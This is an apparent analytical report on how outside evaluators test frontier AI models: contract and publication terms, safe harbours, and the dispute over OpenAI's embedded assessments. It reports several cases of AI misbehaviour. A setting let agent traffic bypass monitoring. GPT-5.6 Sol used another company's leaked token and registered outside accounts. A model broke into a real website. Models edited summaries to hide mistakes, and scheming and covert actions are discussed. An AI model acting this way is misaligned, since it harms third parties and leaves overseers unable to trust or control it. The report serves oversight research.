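Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A British law requiring such testing would give developers a reason to resist an informal American request. But if the United States issued a binding order, developers might have to choose between breaking one country's law and withdrawing from the other's market.

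OpenAI and Anthropic have given Britain a reason to expect access. At a parliamentary hearing in October, their representatives said how they would respond if the institute or the intelligence services warned them about a dangerous model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's representative said the company could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled, while Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. The institute will struggle to produce such evidence about a model it hasn't been allowed to test.

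## Which terms do developers set before an assessment begins, and which can they defend?

An evaluator outside government usually has to sign a contract before it sees an unreleased model. The contract sets out who may use the developer's systems, how they may use them and what they may say afterwards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend agreeing on these terms in advance, so that a developer is less likely to restrict access once the evaluator has found something worrying. But when the evaluator signs, it doesn't yet know what it will want to publish, so it may give up a right without knowing how much that right will matter.

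Most of the usual terms have a legitimate purpose. A developer can defend a term if it prevents a real harm and no narrower term would prevent that harm equally well. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because the contracts are usually confidential.

### The terms OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The tester is a "Supplier" in one excerpt and a "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract.

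The first excerpt lets the evaluator use its own work noncommercially for research, teaching and academic publication, as long as it doesn't disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI for review and written approval before any publication or disclosure, even if the work contains nothing confidential. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its grounds for refusing.

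Few reports would be free of confidential information as OpenAI defines it. The definition covers information about the company's business, products and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract. It also covers unreleased models and everything they output. A model counts as unreleased if the general public doesn't have it on the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the definition extends to "versions and snapshots".

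Those last words matter because evaluators often test an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version that the public never gets. On a plain reading, results from such a version stay confidential even after OpenAI launches the finished model, although they may be the best evidence of what that model can do without its safeguards.

Because the contract's terms are confidential, an evaluator cannot tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI eased this by publishing the excerpts, since the contracts exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. But the evaluator would still need permission to disclose a term that OpenAI left out, such as its fee. A developer may have good reason to keep a fee or a security procedure secret, but it has no comparable reason to hide its power to block a report. A narrower confidentiality clause would protect fees and security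 procedures while letting the evaluator describe its access and publication rights.

### What an evaluator could say about an alarming finding

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May, an evaluator working under these terms finds that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen more infectious.

The evaluator can tell OpenAI immediately, and that may be enough. When METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's internal agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. But they note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act.

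If OpenAI does nothing, the evaluator needs its written permission to publish the model's answers, or even to describe the finding in general terms. Without permission, it can't warn another developer whose model may have the same problem. It can't tell a journalist that it asked to publish and OpenAI refused. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. They contain no exception for a voluntary warning to a government agency. (Whistleblower laws may protect someone who gives such a warning anyway, and the full contracts may contain exceptions that OpenAI didn't publish.)

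The evaluator has more freedom to publish if OpenAI releases the model. One excerpt allows non-commercial research publications based on the public version without prior approval, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute the same thing in 2025. The evaluator could repeat its test on the public product in June and publish the result. But the product's safeguards may block the dangerous answer, leaving the evaluator with only a harmless result to report.

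If OpenAI never releases the model, the evaluator may have to wait much longer. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. After two years, the model would probably be well behind the frontier, and OpenAI's staff might have used it internally for most of that time.

The danger of publishing the answers doesn't justify stopping the evaluator from reporting the finding to someone who can act on it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators first report serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. They could then take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. A contract could name the agency in advance and define how serious a concern must be. The researchers concede that developers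 may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report them to the government. But a right to go to the board poses little risk to a developer, because board members must already keep the company's secrets.

### Does publication review have to mean approval?

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check facts. It says it aims to allow publication that advances understanding of safety, and lists three reports published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5.

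These reports show that OpenAI does give its approval, but not how often it refuses or what it asked evaluators to remove, because there would be no public record of a report it blocked.

A developer doesn't need the power to approve a report in order to correct errors or protect secrets. To correct an error, it only has to see the draft, point out the mistake and, if the evaluator disagrees, publish a reply. To protect a secret, it only needs to have the secret removed from the report. A developer may also want to keep an unannounced product out of the news, or fix a vulnerability before attackers learn of it. Both are good reasons for an embargo, which delays publication until a set date, but they don't justify an indefinite veto.

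Other agreements come closer to this. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the participating companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology, writes its own public reports and lets developers identify confidential business information beforehand. The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's excerpts and the proposal by Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

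| Terms | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer may remove | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, for work on unreleased models | OpenAI, in writing | Anything, since it can refuse approval | The excerpts require no notice |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | METR, though a company could withdraw from the exercise partway through | Any non-public information about itself | A note only if METR considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
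| SecureBio's policy | SecureBio | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results | Whether removals materially affect the conclusions |
| Proposal by Charnock, Williams and colleagues | The evaluator | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether removals materially affect the conclusions |

METR's terms show that an evaluator can control its report and still leave readers unaware that evidence was removed. METR admits that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mark every removal. It called its choice of which removals to mark "a subjective judgment call". A blacked-out line, or a note that a company removed a sentence, would show readers where evidence is missing without revealing any secrets.

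Secrets and unwelcome findings can be hard to separate. A report that a monitor misses every action taken through a certain tool is unfavourable to the developer but also useful to attackers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a proposal by Dario Amodei that developers may redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the weakest of these categories, since almost any bad result could cost a company sales. A contract could limit it to information that would help a competitor build or sell its own product.

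Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which lets a developer block the findings as long as the evaluator can disclose that the assessment took place, its date and its purpose. They expect the clause to make developers more willing to take part, but also to let them suppress bad news. It may be a reasonable compromise for a company that has never invited evaluators before, but it is too permissive for one that already cites outside audits as evidence of its safety, because that company could publish the favourable audits and suppress the others.

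Developers' own descriptions of their terms are sometimes hard to check. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said it made the final decision on which parts of an evaluator's report appear in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. Zhipu AI said it had committed to reproducing an independent report without redactions. But Zhipu also wrote that it "intend[s]" to share its model with evaluators, so it may have been describing a plan rather than an existing arrangement.

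OpenAI's terms seem to have become more varied since the excerpts appeared. OpenAI was one of the four companies that let METR publish the *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval, and its 2026 agreements gave Transluce editorial control and Apollo Research the right to describe its limits. SecureBio says it follows its own policy in every assessment, including its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transluce is still not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, so the strictest part of the 2025 excerpts remains in at least one recent agreement. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would review its approach to outside testing, its list of topics included scope, internet access, monitoring and incident reporting, but not publication.

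### Vetting the evaluator's staff

A developer wants to know who outside evaluators are before giving them access to its systems. Background checks can reveal that an evaluator is a thief or a foreign agent, and a conflict-of-interest declaration can reveal that an evaluator owns shares in a rival. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the Forum's member companies, also calls for evaluators with expertise suited to the risk, such as biologists for biological weapons.

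But a developer that may reject anyone without giving a reason can use vetting to exclude its critics. A very strict rule can also exclude critics unintentionally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn against excluding everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer, because so few people have the necessary expertise.

A narrower term would list the grounds for rejection before the evaluator proposes anyone, require the developer to give its reason in writing, and let the evaluator choose the replacement. A developer can't always give details, for example if its information comes from an intelligence service. It can still say that its objection concerns security, and an independent person both sides trust could check that claim.

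### Security rules

Security rules are the easiest terms to defend. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list company-managed laptops, two-factor authentication, activity logs, escorts and restrictions on taking copies off site. Some of these rules can increase what an evaluator sees, because a developer has less reason to withhold documents that can't leave the building. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show they can handle sensitive access before they receive it. That is reasonable, provided the developer says in advance what would count as proof.

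Rules meant to protect the developer's secrets can also give it control over the evaluator's work. If an evaluator's notes exist only on a company laptop, the company can read them during the audit and keep them afterwards. Activity logs show which files the evaluator opened, so the team under examination could learn which problem the evaluator was about to find. An employee may speak less freely if an escort from the company is listening.

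The developer can limit these effects without giving up the protection. It could let only its security staff read the logs and forbid them to discuss the contents with the audited team unless they suspect misuse. A neutral third party could hold the evaluator's notes in escrow, an option Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention. Escorts could wait outside during interviews.

Evaluators also need to keep some information secret, because a developer that learns the questions in a test can train its model to answer them, which would make later scores mean little. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private, forbids developers to train on any of its tasks, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't optimise for particular questions. It also adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere, to its files.

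These precautions conflict with developers' wish to log everything on their systems. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that evaluators testing a model before release could ask it to retain none of their data, but that this wasn't technically possible for some new models. In those cases, the developer could promise not to train on the logs and to delete them by a set date. If it kept that promise, the evaluator would be almost as well protected.

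### Limits on methods

Developers restrict what evaluators may do partly because tests can cause damage. An attack on a live monitoring system, for example, may set off false alarms or interrupt other people's work. Vague limits can cause problems too. According to OpenAI, in the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, the institute's instructions listed the systems that were out of bounds but didn't cover how the agents could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol then used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. It also registered accounts with outside services. The institute considers the missing instruction a possible cause.

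However, a limit on methods can hide the weakness an attacker would use. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report METR's view that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR might well have missed them if its contract had allowed it only to read documents about the monitor.

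A narrower restriction on testing covers only the harmful action and leaves other methods open. A contract might forbid attacks on systems outside the company and require a warning before any test that could interrupt a training run. For tests of live monitors, Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest tagging the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out false alarms. The monitor must not be able to read the tag, or the evaluator would be testing how it handles traffic labeled as harmless.

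Developers and evaluators disagree more about publication than about methods. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders choose their own methods in "open-ended" assessments, because different methods may reveal risks that the developer's tests missed.

### Payment and ownership of results

Evaluators who refuse money from developers need other funding. OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some decline the cash, as METR does for its risk assessments. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing for other assessments, and discloses in every public report whether it received funding.

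A ban on payment by results is necessary, but an evaluator that depends on one customer still has reason to be gentle, because the company can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire somebody else next time. Free use of models can create the same dependence if the evaluator needs it for other research. Disclosing these arrangements helps readers judge the risk, which is another reason not to make the contract's terms confidential. A common fund, like the one in the trial with environmental auditors, would make evaluators less dependent on any single developer, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines how to collect and distribute the money. A single developer can't set up such a fund alone, but it can sign a contract for several assessments in advance, so that the evaluator doesn't lose its income after one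 critical report.

Ownership of the results matters for similar reasons. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, the evaluator either keeps the right to use its work for research or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work in some contracts. OpenAI's ban on commercial use keeps a testing firm from selling what it learned about OpenAI to a competitor. But it could also make it hard to reuse the firm's analysis in a paid comparison of several developers' models, which customers would find useful.

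Whether the developer should own the results depends on what it hired the evaluator to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's claims from "supplementation", in which outsiders add expertise or staff to the developer's own tests. A company that hires a biologist to write test questions can reasonably expect to own them, as it would with any consultant's work. But if it wants an independent opinion on whether its model is safe, owning the results gives it control over that opinion. A licence to use the results internally would be enough for it to fix problems.

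### Bans in the terms of service

Researchers who use a public product don't negotiate a contract, but they accept the developer's terms of service. These terms often forbid attempts to get around safeguards because criminals make such attempts too. A developer may not be able to tell from the prompts alone whether a request for malware comes from a researcher or a thief.

The ban can hide many faults, because a researcher who finds one may lose the account needed to confirm it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compares this with social media companies' efforts to stop researchers and journalists from investigating their platforms. It notes that research on generative AI is harder in one respect, because the content isn't public and can't be seen without an account.

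A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from legal reprisals, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because either one alone leaves them open to a lawsuit or a suspension. Longpre and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *In-house evaluation is not enough*, discusses how outsiders should disclose the flaws they find.

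The idea comes from computer security. The US cyber-security agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policy as authorised and commit to not taking legal action over it. Some AI developers already had programmes for reporting vulnerabilities in 2024, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that these might not protect researchers enough to stop legal risk from discouraging research.

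The main objection to protecting researchers is that an attacker can claim to be one. Developers can reduce this problem by protecting only people who follow certain rules, which could include reporting flaws promptly, avoiding other users' data and keeping dangerous details out of public posts. An attacker could still follow these rules until the day of the attack, so the developer should be free to suspend an account while it investigates. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the developer needs a quick way to restore the account, and Harrington and Vermeulen recommend fast-track appeals for researchers. They also propose that an independent body run researcher access, so that the company under study would not decide who counts as a researcher.

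Evaluators with contracts also need a safe harbour. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the agreement to protect evaluators from liability for tests within the agreed scope and for reporting findings through the agreed process. Otherwise, evaluators may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit.

However, a developer can give up only its own legal claims. OpenAI reported that in one of Irregular's tests, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real internet address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. No promise from OpenAI could have stopped the website's owner from suing Irregular. Evaluators need insurance, an agreement on who pays for damage, or a change in the law to protect them from that risk.

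### Where evaluators' and developers' norms conflict

Evaluators have begun to write down the terms they want. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's invitation to its public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND, among others. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies each part. For example, it asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, states which versions it received and, if its access was insufficient, says so in its public report.

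AEF-1 and the industry's norms first conflict over how much evaluators should see. The Frontier Model Forum's rule is to share the minimum necessary information, and it adds only that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, starts from what the evaluator needs to reach a conclusion. The two rules could lead to the same result if both sides agreed on what is necessary. But the Forum describes developers as deciding when and how deeply to involve outsiders, so the developer's view will usually prevail.

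They also differ on who counts as independent. The Forum allows a company's own staff to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that built and tested the model, though the company can still dismiss them. SecureBio doesn't let any developer exercise organisational or financial control over its assessments, which rules out the developer's own employees.

For publication, the Forum asks for comprehensive reporting of results and openness about uncertainty, but it also expects evaluators to keep to confidentiality agreements, and it doesn't say which takes priority when these conflict. The evaluators' norms do set a priority, since the AI Evaluator Forum's 2026 conditions for embedded assessments require evaluators to keep full editorial control, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

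Evaluators don't want to publish everything, though. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency but also for "selective disclosure", as UK AISI summarises it. Evaluators would withhold details such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons, or effective ways around safeguards. In the paper itself, the institute says that readers need enough information about a test's conditions to judge how far its results apply elsewhere.

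OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In May 2026, it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises the playbook as advising evaluators to disclose the system they tested, the tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, the resources available to them and the checks they made on the results. An evaluator bound by the terms in the 2025 excerpts would need OpenAI's written permission to follow this advice. OpenAI would presumably grant it, in which case it has little reason to keep the clause that requires permission.

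None of these norms binds a developer that hasn't agreed to it. The Frontier Model Forum presents its report as a description of current practices, not as prescribed standards, and AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it. An evaluator that insists on AEF-1 may lose an assessment to one that accepts a veto. The Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments, so those few would have some bargaining power if they all refused the same terms. But a developer can respond by commissioning no assessments as long as outside testing is voluntary.

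## What is the dispute over OpenAI's embedded assessments about?

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Many safety researchers complained that the agreements gave the evaluators much less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase. In early December, Apollo's head of research made a similar complaint about his own team's access, and OpenAI's research chief disputed it.

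### From the pledges to the agreements

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. He committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and said it would take this step whatever its competitors did. Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI that day, according to thezvi. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that Altman also backed Amodei's wider proposal.

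"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because large companies don't let every employee see everything. METR offered a more precise standard in October, as part of a proposed method for assessing alignment. Evaluators would "ideally" have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By that standard, an evaluator studying deception should have access to whatever OpenAI's own deception researchers use, but would not be entitled to see the customer list.

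OpenAI had already given evaluators access on stricter terms. When METR and Redwood Research examined its monitoring system that summer, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI laptops they used never left the building. CNA reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

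Between the pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, according to Boise State Public Radio.

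Observers have had trouble judging the dismissals. Soon afterward, thezvi wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI had felt forced to fire the three. In November he called the reason "ostensible" and left open whether it was justified. Neither account describes the information the three shared, and without that an outsider can't tell whether sharing it was a serious leak or ordinary cooperation with an evaluator.

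The three researchers' complaint about the assessments doesn't depend on why they lost their jobs. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week he watched outside evaluators negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already publicly committed the company, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak concluded from the November terms that Altman's phrase had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Both men have a grievance against their former employer, but anyone can check their complaint against the terms OpenAI announced.

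The dismissals may also affect the assessments directly, because employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information they gave outsiders will probably be careful about what they tell assessors. Even if the dismissals were fair, OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may share.

### The four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November and said that evaluators would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro reports that the resources OpenAI listed include source code, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the staff responsible. No evaluator gets the whole list. The table combines OpenAI's and the evaluators' descriptions.

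| Evaluator | Question | Duration | Materials | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, records of training interventions, monitors and the behaviour they flagged | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
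| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Not reported | Checkpoints from that run, records of training and test attempts, monitoring records | None listed for this assessment | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks; both sides intend a further eight or so in early 2027 | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | A report under Transluce's control, without results on internal-only models |
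| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Findings as the work proceeds |

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions support her claim, since OpenAI promises "researchers who can provide context" to Apollo and Transluce but not to METR. She also objected that none of the groups gets access to Slack, where employees message each other. For some questions, old messages are better evidence than interviews. If an engineer warned on Slack in June that a monitor was failing, the message would show what the company knew at the time, while an interview in December would depend on the engineer remembering the warning and being willing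 to repeat it.

The four also will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though thezvi considers such checks the main job of an embedded evaluator. All four could therefore report favorable results about the models even if OpenAI had skipped a step in its release procedure.

Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. thezvi says its agreement looks like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but a company that might get another such offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

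OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The November terms are better than the summer terms in at least one respect, because they allow Apollo to tell readers about redactions.

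OpenAI also has a reason for caution that the pledge did not mention. Six METR employees were already working inside Anthropic, a competitor, when OpenAI signed with METR. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and METR staff could carry information between these two companies. METR could address most of the risk without narrowing the assessment by sending different people to each company and keeping their notes separate.

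The critics are right that the pledge was broken. An OpenAI researcher who studies deception doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague, can read Slack, and doesn't lose access after six weeks. But this doesn't show that the assessments are useless. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation who called METR's agreement extremely narrow, also described the four assessments as reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones.

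### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of the four. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not incentivise subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the developer's safeguards and oversight.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour) do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
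- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will work in two stages and publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can prompt intermediate checkpoints and read the model's attempts at training tasks, along with the reward and any available reasoning for each attempt. Its access covers agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or endangers intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

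Intellectual property is the broadest of these grounds, because almost everything about how OpenAI trains a model is valuable to a competitor. Apollo can't check the reason for withholding a document it hasn't seen. Suppose OpenAI withholds a reward scheme that has accidentally taught a model to hide errors. The scheme is both a trade secret and unfavourable, so OpenAI could honestly cite intellectual property. Letting Apollo read the scheme on a company laptop and redacting it from the report would protect the secret as well as withholding it.

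OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The rule keeps uninformed people from misleading the evaluators and stops unrelated secrets from spreading. But if an employee who isn't on the list wants to report that a manager suppressed a test result, Apollo has to tell OpenAI about the approach before hearing the report. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on its list, which helps them reach an expert OpenAI forgot to include but doesn't help an employee who is afraid of being identified.

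Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember or guess, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. It works well when Apollo has records to check the remark against. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can confirm this from the monitor's logs, provided they fall within the agreed scope. Otherwise, Apollo depends on OpenAI's attestation.

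Under the redaction rule, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then describe how the removal affects its findings and readers' ability to judge them. Readers will know that evidence is missing, but they will have to trust Apollo about what it showed.

Apollo wants more than this. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including to all relevant data and logs, even those a developer would rather hide. It calls the pilot a first step.

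### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at a developer, to establish the worst that the developer's AI agents might plausibly do. For the survey, METR asked for the code used in training and the company's simulation tools. According to thezvi, it had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI agreed to a first phase that covers one reinforcement learning run, its largest so far. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that this scope is "less expansive" than the proposal. The two sides have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

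The survey could let METR look for the most worrying behaviour anywhere in the company, including in small experiments and internal tools that few people watch, whereas a study of one run can show how often misbehaviour occurred in that run, when it began and whether the monitors detected it. Starting with the largest run makes sense if bigger runs produce more capable and therefore more dangerous models. But studying that run is a poor substitute for the survey if the worst behaviour occurs elsewhere, as it did in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cyber-security test.

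OpenAI disclosed the difference in a footnote, so readers who see it should not mistake the agreement for the full proposal. The agreement also lets METR choose its own methods within its narrow scope, which is very important for finding failures OpenAI hasn't thought of.

### The December quarrel

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of Apollo's assessment as one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their makers intend, according to Infobae's summary of the TechCrunch report.

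Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. The Arabic news site Elbadil reports that an OpenAI technical employee called Roon also replied, saying that the "part" was the full training run of a frontier model, GPT-Next.

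Much of what Meinke and Chen say is compatible. The run covers only reinforcement learning, so Meinke can fairly call even the largest such run one part of one model's training, and Chen can still fairly call it a large amount of material. They disagree about whether Apollo's access extends beyond the run, which Meinke described as the whole scope and Chen as the initial access.

The November terms partly support Chen. OpenAI listed Apollo's materials as access "for the first stage", and Apollo plans a separate report on training incentives. Starting with a training run and examining internal use later would make sense. But Apollo agreed to assess four claims, and its head of research presumably knows what OpenAI told his team about the scope. If OpenAI had already promised records of internal use for the second stage, Chen could have settled much of the dispute by saying so.

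Chen also objected to public pressure during unfinished talks, and that objection has some merit. People negotiate more openly if they don't expect to read about each offer the next day, and a company that feels ambushed may offer the next evaluator less. But Altman made his pledge in public, and OpenAI got credit for it. Apollo had also bargained for the right to disclose its conditions and limits. It is unclear whether that right covers the state of unfinished talks, but a right to complain only after the assessment would be much less useful, because by then nobody could widen the scope.

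Nightingale took Apollo's side in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient" for verifying what Apollo is supposed to assess. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, had criticised the programme since November, so the memo isn't neutral. The prediction is still useful because readers will be able to check it against Apollo's reports.

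Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. People outside the talks therefore can't tell whether Apollo had asked for internal records or how OpenAI responded. If OpenAI refused a request, it would need to justify the refusal. If it hadn't answered one, continued silence would become a delay. If Apollo hadn't yet asked, Meinke's complaint would be premature. Apollo had not announced a start date for its four months, so it is also unclear whether the talks were using up time it needed for the work.

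### Could one training run settle the four claims?

A complete reinforcement learning run is the best evidence for testing the claim that training did not incentivise subversion. Apollo could search for attempts in which the model deceived its overseers and see whether they earned high rewards. A few clear cases would refute the claim for that run, but confirming it is much harder. Suppose the run contains ten million attempts, and Apollo reads 3,000 chosen at random without finding any rewarded subversion. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 attempts. Apollo can do better by using software to search for suspicious attempts, but the software may miss the same things OpenAI's monitors missed.

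A clean run would also leave OpenAI's other models unexamined. OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, altered the summaries it used to continue its work to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users. OpenAI separately counted 27 instances in which an unreleased model edited such summaries, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The question therefore arises for more than one model, though OpenAI cautions that these reports don't show how often such things happen.

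**Evaluations and red teaming.** To test whether it can provoke subversion, Apollo needs a model to prompt, time to write realistic tests, and enough information about training to interpret the results. It doesn't need records of many runs, and could learn a good deal about a model from the checkpoints of one run. If the model passes, Apollo has to consider whether the model recognised the tests or had trained on similar ones. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. Evaluators need the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

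Apollo has met this problem before, in a 2025 experiment with OpenAI. The experiment measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. Training against scheming cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that part of the drop might come from models getting better at recognising tests.

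More recent evidence complicates this, because models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An evaluator who knows only the test results can't tell whether they overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use. To find out, Apollo would need to compare them with records of the same model in use, which a training run doesn't contain.

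Examining one training run can't settle whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, because the relevant evidence is in the logs of that use. A clean training run would be some evidence against an attempt, to the extent that models behave in internal use as they did in training, but Apollo would be inferring what happened instead of checking the logs.

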